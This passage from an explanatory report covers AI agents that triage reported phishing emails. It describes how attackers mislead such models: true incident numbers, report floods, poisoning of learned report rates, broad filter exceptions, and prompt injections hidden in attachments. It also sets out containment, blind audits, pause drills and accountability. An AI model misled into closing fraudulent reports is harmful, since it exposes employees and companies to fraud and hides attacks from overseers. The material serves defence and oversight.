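Attackers can also mislead a model with true information. The day after the Microsoft email outage of 12 November 2026, phishing emails cited its real incident number, EX1550543. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says Phishing Emails Exploit a Real Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026), the emails warned that mail delayed by the outage would disappear after 24 hours unless the recipient followed a link to restore it.

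The timing made the story believable because employees knew their email had failed, and some were probably still waiting for messages. Microsoft marked the incident as resolved only on 13 November, the day the emails appeared, according to CyberSec24's *Fake Microsoft 365 Outage Notices Target User Logins* (2026).

Microsoft first described the targets as organisations in several US sectors, and Jasmin and colleagues later described them as worldwide. In its first account, Microsoft did not say how many messages or victims there were. It considered the campaign consistent with password theft but had not confirmed that any passwords were stolen.

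A triage agent that looked up the incident number would have found a real incident with the right date and symptoms. If it had counted this as evidence that the email was genuine, the lookup would have made its verdict worse. Microsoft advises checking such notices in the admin center, its control panel for customers, but a matching incident number proves only that there was an outage. The agent also needed to check whether Microsoft had sent the notice and whether it was going to delete delayed mail.

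The sender and the link were better evidence. The emails came from three domains with no connection to Microsoft, and the links went through SendGrid, a legitimate mail-delivery service, before redirecting to an unrelated site. The links could have passed a check that looked only at SendGrid's reputation. Comparing the claimed sender with the domain should have caught the emails. However, the display name combined a prefix specific to the recipient's organisation with "Outage Notification" or "Service Health", so the email could seem to come from the company's own IT department. A detector that makes this comparison therefore needs the company's own name on its list, as well as Microsoft's.

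When a detail seems to show that a message is legitimate, analysts can ask whether an outsider could have known it. Incident numbers, executives' names and conference dates are public. The amount of an unpaid invoice is better evidence, but an attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox could find that too.

### Floods that bury a serious report

An attacker can use up analysts' time by sending a crude phishing email to hundreds of employees, many of whom report it. A fraudulent request to change a supplier's bank details arrives among those reports. Closing reports automatically helps little, because the crude emails are malicious and the agent correctly passes them on.

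Attackers already flood individual mailboxes through list bombing, in which they sign a victim's address up for so many newsletters that the confirmations hide an important message, such as a bank's notice of a transfer. *Email Threat Trends Report Q3 2025*, from the email security vendor VIPRE, covers this practice. VIPRE also warns that routine commercial mail is dulling people's attention, according to emailexpert's *Cybercriminals Use Creative New Tactics to Evade Email Security*. Both problems concern inboxes, but an employee who reports everything in a flooded inbox can overload the triage queue too.

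Suppose a team can open 800 reports a week and 300 decoy gift-card scams arrive in one morning. If analysts work in order of arrival, the next report waits almost two working days. Ordering by expected loss per minute helps a great deal. In the earlier example, that figure was $317 for a single gift-card scam and $2,000 for the bank-details request, so analysts would open the request before any of the decoys. Grouping also helps if the software recognises the decoys as one campaign that an analyst can resolve in five minutes.

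The two methods can work against each other when the decoys vary. If the software sorts them into 20 groups of 15, each group is worth $2,850 a minute, because 15 people are at risk. All 20 groups then go ahead of the bank-details request, delaying it by 100 minutes. A team can prevent this by keeping one analyst on payment requests and privileged accounts, however long the rest of the queue gets.

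A flood appears as a sharp rise in reports of similar, unsophisticated messages. When it affects only one mailbox, the analyst should look for the message that differs from the rest, checking the employee's bank and account notices first. Managers under pressure may want to loosen the rules for automatic closure until the queue is back to normal. Loosening them would help the attacker more than the flood does, so the team should rule it out in advance.

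### Reports that teach the wrong lesson

Attackers can gradually mislead systems that learn from past reports. An attacker who controls an employee's account could repeatedly report a supplier's genuine invoices as phishing until the system starts to block them. An outsider can try to make a dangerous type of email look routine.

The second method works even if analysts label every report correctly. Suppose analysts investigated 20 of last month's 100 reports about a file-sharing service, and the system uses that 20% rate to prioritize the next one. An attacker then sends harmless imitations of the service's notices. Employees report 300 of them, and analysts correctly close them all. The rate falls to 20 in 400, or 5%, just before the real attack arrives. The system that Turcotte and colleagues built for Sophos uses rates like this, though it combines them with other information.

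The SOC might notice one or two accounts sending several reports about a long-trusted sender, or a type of report becoming common and harmless within a few days. Counting each campaign once limits the damage. If the 300 imitations came from three campaigns, the rate in the example would fall only to about 19%. Park and colleagues removed duplicates for a similar reason. Duplicates and incomplete emails together made up nearly a quarter of the 3.8 million emails they received.

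A more basic protection is to validate reports before using them, as the Anti-Phishing Working Group does. A company can treat an employee's report as a reason to examine an email, but never as a training label. It should also record which reports influenced each change to the model, so that it can undo the change if a reporting account turns out to be compromised. Analysts' feedback needs approval too, because their accounts can also be compromised.

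### Exceptions that let forged mail through

Many companies set their email filter to deliver mail from certain senders regardless of what it detects. According to the trade site SMTPedia, Microsoft found that in September 2026 these exceptions applied to 63% of emails that forged the addresses of business services. Microsoft's third-quarter report, *Email threat landscape* (2026), also warns that malicious emails forging familiar business services exposed the risks of such overrides.

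The 63% is a share of messages, not of customers, so a few large organisations with broad exceptions could account for much of it. It also doesn't measure how many recipients fell for the emails. But these messages had forged senders, the kind of phishing that sender checks are best at catching, and customers had set the filter to ignore the results of those checks.

Administrators usually have a good reason for making an exception. On 6 February 2026, an administrator on Docusign's user forum described having to release almost 2,000 Docusign emails by hand (gschultz, 2026, *dse_na3@docusign.net quarantined by Microsoft Purview Defender as Phishing*). This was during the faulty-rule incident EX1227432, though the administrator did not identify the cause. An administrator in that position could easily allow all email from Docusign's domain. The exception would remain after Microsoft had fixed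 the fault, and would cover forged Docusign emails as well as real ones.

Mail routing can unintentionally create a similar gap. Microsoft describes phishing that exploits complex routing and misconfigured protection against forged senders to appear to come from inside the recipient's own organisation. Organisations whose mail goes directly to Office 365 are not exposed to this method.

When a reported email failed its sender checks but still reached the inbox, the filter may have detected the forgery and delivered the email anyway because of an exception. An agent should therefore not treat delivery as evidence that an email is safe. The analyst who confirms the phishing should also find the exception and narrow it. A safer exception would admit Docusign mail only when it carries Docusign's valid signature, and would expire after a week unless someone renewed it. Microsoft also lets customers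 make exceptions to its new injection filter, so an overly broad exception could switch off that protection too.

The instructions a company writes for its own triage model are another local setting that can undo detection, as Litvak found.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Microsoft advises companies to assume that some injections will succeed and to design their systems to contain them. For triage, the most important step is to separate the part that reads the email from the part that can act on it.

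The reading model would have no tools. It would fill in a short form with fixed choices, such as who the sender claims to be and whether the email asks for a click, a reply or a payment. An ordinary program would extract the links, phone numbers and bank account numbers, because it cannot follow instructions in the text. A second component would look up those details and decide what to do, without seeing the email's wording. For the carpet-cleaning invoice described earlier, this component would receive "payment requested", the amount, the account number and the domain. An instruction hidden in the PDF would have no direct way to reach it.

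The browser that opens links needs the same isolation. An agent that can both search company mail and visit an attacker's website could carry information from one to the other. If the browser has no access to the mail, an injection on the page cannot make it leak messages.

Giving a triage system few permissions also limits the damage. Microsoft's triage agent, for example, cannot delete mail or disable accounts. For coding assistants and other agents that run on employees' computers, Microsoft Defender inspects an action before the agent takes it and the response afterwards, and can block either. A triage system could use a similar check to block any closure that breaks the company's rules, whatever justification the model generates.

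Facts from outside the message, such as the supplier's bank details on file, are harder for the attacker to control. Sending analysts the reports where these facts conflict with the model's assessment, as suggested earlier, need not take much time. If, for illustration, 5% of the 881 closures in the earlier example had such a conflict, analysts would have 44 more reports to read, which would take a little over seven hours.

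### What these defences leave unsolved

An injection can still make the reading model fill in the form wrongly. If the model records "no request" for an email that asks for a payment, the second component will work correctly but from false information. A program that searches separately for amounts and account numbers would catch some of these errors, but it would miss a request like "Can you sort out the usual transfer today?"

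Restricting permissions protects against deletion and data theft better than against phishing. A phisher wants the system to close the report, and closing reports is the one power an automatic triage agent must keep to save any time.

Facts from outside a message can also make an attack look safe. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft observed an automated business email compromise campaign that reached more than 67,000 users in 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That averages about 1.6 people per organisation, so an agent searching for other copies would often have found none. Attackers can also learn which facts a system checks and make them look right, for example by buying a domain that matches their link.

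Sending a case with conflicting facts to an analyst helps only if the analyst sees something other than the attacker's version. An agent's explanation may repeat the email's claims in the confident style of a security report, and analysts who see a wrong "not malicious" verdict miss far more attacks. Analysts should see the conflicting facts first and be able to read the agent's summary afterwards.

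The hardest attacks to catch come from a real supplier's mailbox, as in the carpet-cleaning case, and use no trick on the model. Every detail except the account number may be true, so only a call to the supplier is likely to expose the fraud.

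## Human oversight: testing, auditing and stopping the system

People rarely notice a model's wrong closures unless they look for them. A team that allows automatic closure therefore needs to test the model on the team's own reports before release, re-examine a sample of closures afterwards, and keep enough trained people to take the work back. The samples have to be larger than most teams would guess. Microsoft's agent caught all 11 attacks in Bono's sample, but that result is still compatible with a recall of 76%.

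### Testing on the organisation's own reports

A supplier's test results are a poor guide to how a model will perform elsewhere. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that models trained in one SOC consistently fail to generalise to others, partly because they learn local patterns, such as a machine that is always harmless because it runs the company's own scans. Only one of the 87 core studies they reviewed tested a system in more than one environment. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Congress's audit office, notes that no widely accepted criteria exist for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence.

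The team should use consecutive recent reports, so that nobody picks only the memorable ones. Two reviewers label each report without seeing the model's verdict or each other's labels, and a third person settles disagreements.

Raw agreement between reviewers is misleading when most reports are harmless. Two people who each labelled 11.88% of reports malicious at random would agree 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Reviewers who agree on 95% of reports have a kappa of (0.95 − 0.79) ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 0.76. If each reviewer catches 83% of attacks, as unaided analysts did on one group of emails in Bono's trial, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 3% of attacks. The real figure is probably higher, because a well-made fraud can fool both.

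Old reports are an imperfect test of a model because the phishing page has often disappeared, which makes classification harder, and reputation services have had time to list the domain, which makes it much easier. A team can avoid both problems by running the model in shadow mode on live reports. The model then records a verdict on each new report but can't close any, and analysts don't see the verdicts. Microsoft's agent would need a workaround because it resolves alerts that it judges to be false positives and displays its verdicts on the incident page. A team could reopen those alerts automatically and give reviewers copies of the emails outside Defender.

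### How many attacks the test needs

Only the attacks in a test help to measure recall. If a model's true recall is r, the chance that it catches all n attacks is rⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives 0.05^(1/n), the lowest plausible recall for a model that catches them all (a one-sided 95% bound). The last column below assumes the 11.88% base rate from Bono's sample.

| Attacks in the test, all caught | Recall is at least | Reports to label |
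|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 93 |
| 29 | 90% | about 240 |
| 59 | 95% | about 500 |
| 299 | 99% | about 2,520 |

Most models will miss some attacks, so the team needs to estimate recall, the share of attacks the model catches, with a margin of error. The number of attacks required is about 1.96² × r(1 − r) ÷ d², where r is the expected recall and d is the margin. For a recall of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or 138 attacks. If about 12% of reports are malicious, the team must label about 1,160 reports to find that many attacks. If only 5% are malicious, it must label about 2,770. The smaller sample would also include about 1,020 harmless reports, enough to measure a 10% false-alarm rate to within two percentage points.

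Labelling 1,160 reports twice takes 93 hours at 2.4 minutes per label, the pace of the control group on harmless mail in Bono's trial. Those analysts worked from prepared folders of evidence, but at ten minutes per label the work takes 387 hours. A small team could reasonably accept a margin of error of ten percentage points and give the model less authority to compensate. That margin requires about 290 reports, about 35 of them attacks.

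Another way to save labour is to add confirmed attacks from the past year to the test set. This distorts precision, but the team can calculate precision from the original run alone. It also biases recall in the model's favour, because the added attacks are all ones that somebody noticed.

### Widening authority in stages

Before seeing any results, the team should write down the conditions for each increase in the system's authority, because people who have just bought a product will find reasons to accept disappointing ones. Here is an example for a team that receives about 1,000 reports a week.

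| Stage | What the model may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Record verdicts that analysts can't see | Catches at least 124 of 138 attacks |
| Ordering | Put the queue in order while analysts still open every report | Four weeks with no report past the maximum waiting time |
| Narrow closure | Close one familiar kind of mail, such as newsletters from known senders | 360 blind audits with no miss |
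| Wider closure | Close reports outside the protected classes | Three months of audits within the agreed limit, and a successful pause drill |
| Response | Quarantine confirmed phishing | No further stage: suspending an account still needs approval |

A score of 124 out of 138 puts the true recall between about 84% and 94%. The team also needs to decide which events would move the system back a stage, such as a missed payment fraud or a new model from the supplier. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) recommend evaluation gates of this kind in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, and advise blocking deployment if quality drops during monitoring.

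### Auditing closures blind

After release, the team has to check closed reports to learn how many were attacks. Reviewers shouldn't see the model's verdict or reasons, because in Bono's trial a wrong "not malicious" verdict raised analysts' miss rate from 17% to 46%.

Hiding the model's verdict achieves little if reviewers know that the model closed every report in the pile. The team can mix in reports that the model flagged, along with some known attacks, which also let the team measure how often reviewers catch an attack. If they catch 33 of 40, their catch rate is about 83%, although with so few attacks the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 91%.

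Suppose a share q of closures are really attacks. The chance that a random audit of n closures contains none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three. If reviewers find no attacks in a random audit of 300 closures, q is probably below about 1%.

That calculation assumes reviewers recognise every attack. If they catch 83%, the probability of finding a miss in each audited closure is 0.83q, and the bound becomes 3 ÷ (0.83n). Keeping the bound at 1% then takes about 360 audited closures, the figure in the table. The condition is strict, because even if only one closure in 1,000 were an attack, the audit would find at least one about a quarter of the time. A single failure should therefore lead to an investigation and a second audit before anyone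 abandons the plan.

A 1% bound on the share of closures that are attacks still allows about nine attacks among 881 closures.

In the 1,000-report example, 24 of the 881 closed reports are attacks. An audit of 300 closed reports would include about eight of them, and reviewers who catch 83% of attacks would find about seven. Adjusting for the attacks reviewers miss and scaling to all closed reports (7 ÷ 300 ÷ 0.83 × 881) gives an estimate of about 25 missed attacks, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 50. The model flagged another 95 attacks, so its estimated recall is about 79%, with a plausible range of 65% to 90%.

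### What a full audit would cost

By the earlier estimate, a blind review of all 881 closures would take about 35 hours, find about 20 of the 24 missed attacks and raise about 300 false alarms. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to settle, that adds 50 hours. At a wage of $40 an hour, the total of 85 hours costs about $170 for each attack found.

The main arguments against a full review are that few teams have two spare weeks of analyst time for every 1,000 reports, and that an attack found days later may already have done damage. Expense is a weaker argument because most successful frauds cost far more than $170.

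Reading the 300 closures in an audit takes about 12 hours, and settling the roughly 100 false alarms takes another 17. Whoever settles the flags will see about 15 harmless reports for each real attack and may start dismissing flags out of habit. Requiring a specific fact for every dismissal, as the closure rule does, would help.

### Random and risk-weighted samples

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate, but reviewers spend most of their time on mail that was never likely to be dangerous. A risk-weighted sample includes more of the closed cases that look doubtful, such as first messages from unfamiliar senders.

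Suppose 181 of the 881 closures look doubtful and contain 16 of the 24 misses. A random sample of 300 closures would include about eight misses. A sample of 150 doubtful closures and 150 others would include about 15, nearly twice as many for the same number of reviews.

The raw count from the second sample would give a miss rate of 5% instead of 2.7%, so the team weights each result by the number of closures it represents. An audited report from the doubtful group represents 181 ÷ 150, or about 1.2 closures, and one from the rest represents 700 ÷ 150, or about 4.7. With these weights, the 13.3 misses expected in the doubtful group's sample and the 1.7 expected in the other give a total of 24.

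Auditing only the doubtful closures would be a mistake, because a request from a supplier's hijacked mailbox can look ordinary and would then never be audited. A team with limited time could use a random sample of all closures for the monthly figure and spend any remaining hours on the doubtful ones.

### Noticing when performance drifts

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a model's error rate. It can happen because attackers adopt a new method, the company changes its suppliers, or the vendor replaces the model. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing models on reports in chronological order and publishing how performance decays, but they find few researchers have studied drift over long periods.

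Audits detect drift slowly. Suppose a monthly audit of 300 items normally finds about seven misses, and then the miss rate doubles. An alarm set at 12 misses would catch the change in about 70% of months, and at the normal miss rate it would go off by chance about once every 22 months. A month or two could easily pass before the team noticed the change.

Some figures, including the closure rate and the number of flagged reports that analysts reverse, take less work to collect and change sooner. Neither measures misses, but if the closure rate jumps from 88% to 94% in a week, somebody should find out why. Running the fixed set of test emails every week, even when nobody has announced a change, can also reveal that a supplier has altered a hosted model.

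### Approving feedback and keeping useful logs

The team also needs to control changes that its own analysts make to the agent. In Microsoft's product, any analyst with the same permissions as the agent can teach it through feedback, and the product checks only whether that feedback is relevant and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback. The team therefore has to require a second person's approval itself.

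Review by a second person matters most for lessons that make the system more likely to close a report. Before approving one, the team could report a few test emails that the lesson should affect and a few that it shouldn't. Microsoft lets administrators reject lessons only one at a time, so undoing 60 lessons from a compromised analyst account would be tedious while the team is also responding to the compromise.

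When a closure turns out to be wrong, investigators need to reconstruct what the system had in front of it. Megas and colleagues recommend preserving the inputs, outputs and decision chains of AI systems along with their logs. For a closed email report, the record should include:

- the original message and attachments, with any page the system opened
- the versions of the model and instructions, and the lessons in use at the time
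- every search, and whether it found something, found nothing or failed
- the verdict, the score and the rule that permitted closure

The agent's written explanation can't replace this record. "No related activity found" could describe a thorough search or one that timed out.

Microsoft lets customers run the agent under its own identity or an existing user account. With a user account, automatic closures can appear in the log as a named employee's decisions, which is reason enough to give the agent its own identity.

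### Stopping the system and taking the work back

In Microsoft's product, an analyst can overrule an individual verdict without special authority, but only a security administrator can pause the agent. If nobody on the night shift holds that role, the company needs an administrator on call who can act within minutes.

Pausing the agent is usually better than removing it, because removal deletes all the feedback. Neither reopens reports that the agent has already closed, so the team has to work out when the fault began and return every report it has closed since then to the queue.

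Megas and colleagues advise deciding in advance what should trigger the rollback of an AI component, and suggest automatic failover to a trusted version of the model. A customer using a hosted agent may have no earlier version to return to. GAO's definition of a fallback includes manual procedures and rule-based tools, which may be the only options such a customer has.

If the model is paused, a team may no longer have enough analysts to review every report themselves. In the example, the model leaves analysts 119 of the 1,000 weekly reports, so a pause would multiply their queue by more than eight. At ten minutes per report, the full queue would take 167 hours a week, or the work of about four people. A fault could continue for as long as EX1227432, which lasted seven and a half days. The plan for a pause should name the people who would help and put reports involving payment requests or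 privileged accounts first.

Pausing the agent for half a day as a drill will show whether the plan works. Analysts would receive about 100 reports, or 17 hours of work, so four or five people would need to take part. Agents can also stop without warning. If Microsoft's agent runs under a user account and that account's authentication expires, the agent stops until someone renews the authentication. An alarm should go off when reports arrive but no verdicts follow.

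### Who answers for a wrong closure

Suppose the system closes a report about a fraudulent invoice and the company loses $50,000. The analyst on duty never saw the report, and the supplier never promised that the system would catch everything. Unless the company has decided beforehand who is responsible for the system's decisions, everyone involved can truthfully say that someone else made this one.

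The clearest arrangement is to make one named manager responsible for the closure rule. That manager accepts in writing how many missed attacks the company will tolerate, knowing that a model with 80% recall misses about 24 attacks in 1,000 reports at the example's base rate. Analysts are responsible for the reports they open, and the supplier's contract can require notice of any change to the model. If the system follows the rule and still misses an attack, the manager has to justify the rule or change it.

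Ndichu and colleagues note that general frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act, are not tailored to SOC automation. The researchers call for logs that nobody can alter and limits that the system enforces. A written policy against closing payment requests, for example, does little if the software can still close them.

A review of a wrongly closed report should establish whether the evidence existed, whether the system retrieved it, and whether the rule should have kept the report open. In the carpet-cleaning case, the agent closed an early message because the supplier was on the approved list. Blaming the analyst who added that supplier would leave the faulty reasoning in place for every other supplier on the list.

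### Whether analysts lose their skill

Audits and fallback plans rely on analysts still being able to judge an email unaided. The best-known evidence that automation erodes such skills comes from other professions.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, which makes the fall more worrying. But the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of it.

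*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) describes a simulator test of 16 airline pilots. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. Triage consists almost entirely of this kind of mental work.

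There is less direct evidence from phishing, and it is mixed. In Bono's trial, the least experienced analysts had the highest recall, probably because they handle more phishing reports. This suggests that recent practice matters more than seniority. But participants in the study by Tariq and colleagues kept some of their improvement after a language model stopped helping them. That study measured learning over a short period, so a decline after two years of seeing hardly any harmless mail is still possible.

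The risk that analysts will lose skill is plausible enough to justify a precaution that takes little extra work, and a blind audit already provides one. If six analysts share 300 audits a month, each judges 50 messages unaided and can learn from any known attacks they missed. GAO lists sustaining workforce skills among its options for policymakers.

### What official guidance and law require

US guidance on this subject is mostly voluntary and unfinished. Comments on NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile closed in January 2026, and NIST still listed it as a draft in August, when it published *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026). The draft calls for human review of AI-assisted triage, and for human approval or policy checks on network changes that an AI system starts. Under the draft, each organisation decides how many closures to review.

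NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence, shutting down undesired activity and verifying containment before restarting. It uses "super intelligence" in place of the more common "artificial intelligence". It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of a control incident covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. A closure caused by a prompt injection would fall outside this definition, so a SOC needs its own, wider one.

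*Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin from NIST, lists an update to the agency's incident response guide, SP 800-61, as an area for future work.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published non-binding guidelines for secure AI development with CISA and other agencies in November 2023. The guidelines advise operators to monitor a system's inputs and behaviour, and to treat major updates like new versions, because changes to data, models or prompts can affect how the system behaves.

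The EU AI Act is binding, but its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. That class includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity, so an ordinary phishing triage agent will usually fall outside it. Using the same system to evaluate staff, for example by scoring employees on how often they click phishing links, could make it high-risk, because the Act includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers in that class. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them and must keep logs for at least six months. EU lawmakers have been revising when these duties begin, so a company whose system might be high-risk should check the current text.

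Data-protection law affects almost every European deployment. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. When an agent searches other employees' mailboxes for copies of a reported email, or compares the email with their past mail, it processes messages that they, unlike the person who reported the email, have not chosen to show the SOC.

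In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his private messages. The court considered whether the employer had warned him, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. For triage, this suggests telling staff what the system searches, searching by sender and link before opening anyone's mail, and setting a date for deleting audit copies. National rules can add requirements, such as Germany's, which give works councils a say over technology that can monitor employees.

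### Approving every action or supervising by sample

People who want a human to approve every decision can cite the weak evidence for autonomy. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that research does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work. Antipov would let an agent investigate freely within its authority, but would put tighter limits on its power to block systems, remove access or close cases. GAO's options for policymakers include requiring human authorisation for consequential actions that an AI system initiates.

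Those who prefer supervision by sample reply that teams seldom carry out universal review in practice. Davison (2026), in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, reports on a survey of 250 IT and security professionals for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. Respondents left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. The 60% is a share of respondents, not of alerts, and Prophet Security benefits from the finding. Still, a team can't properly approve every closure if it can't open every report.

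Approval can also become a formality. An analyst who spent 20 seconds on each of the 881 closures could approve them all in about five hours, but 20 seconds is too short to check a supplier's bank details. The analyst would also see the agent's verdict each time, which could sway the decision. Approval of this kind would give the company very little extra protection.

The case for requiring human approval is strong for account suspensions and other disruptive actions, because they are few and the approver can look at evidence beyond the original verdict. For closures, auditing a blind sample is a better use of the same hours than approving each one, provided analysts still read every report in the protected classes. A team that can't spare about 29 hours a month to audit 300 closures and resolve the false alarms should use the model only to order the queue.
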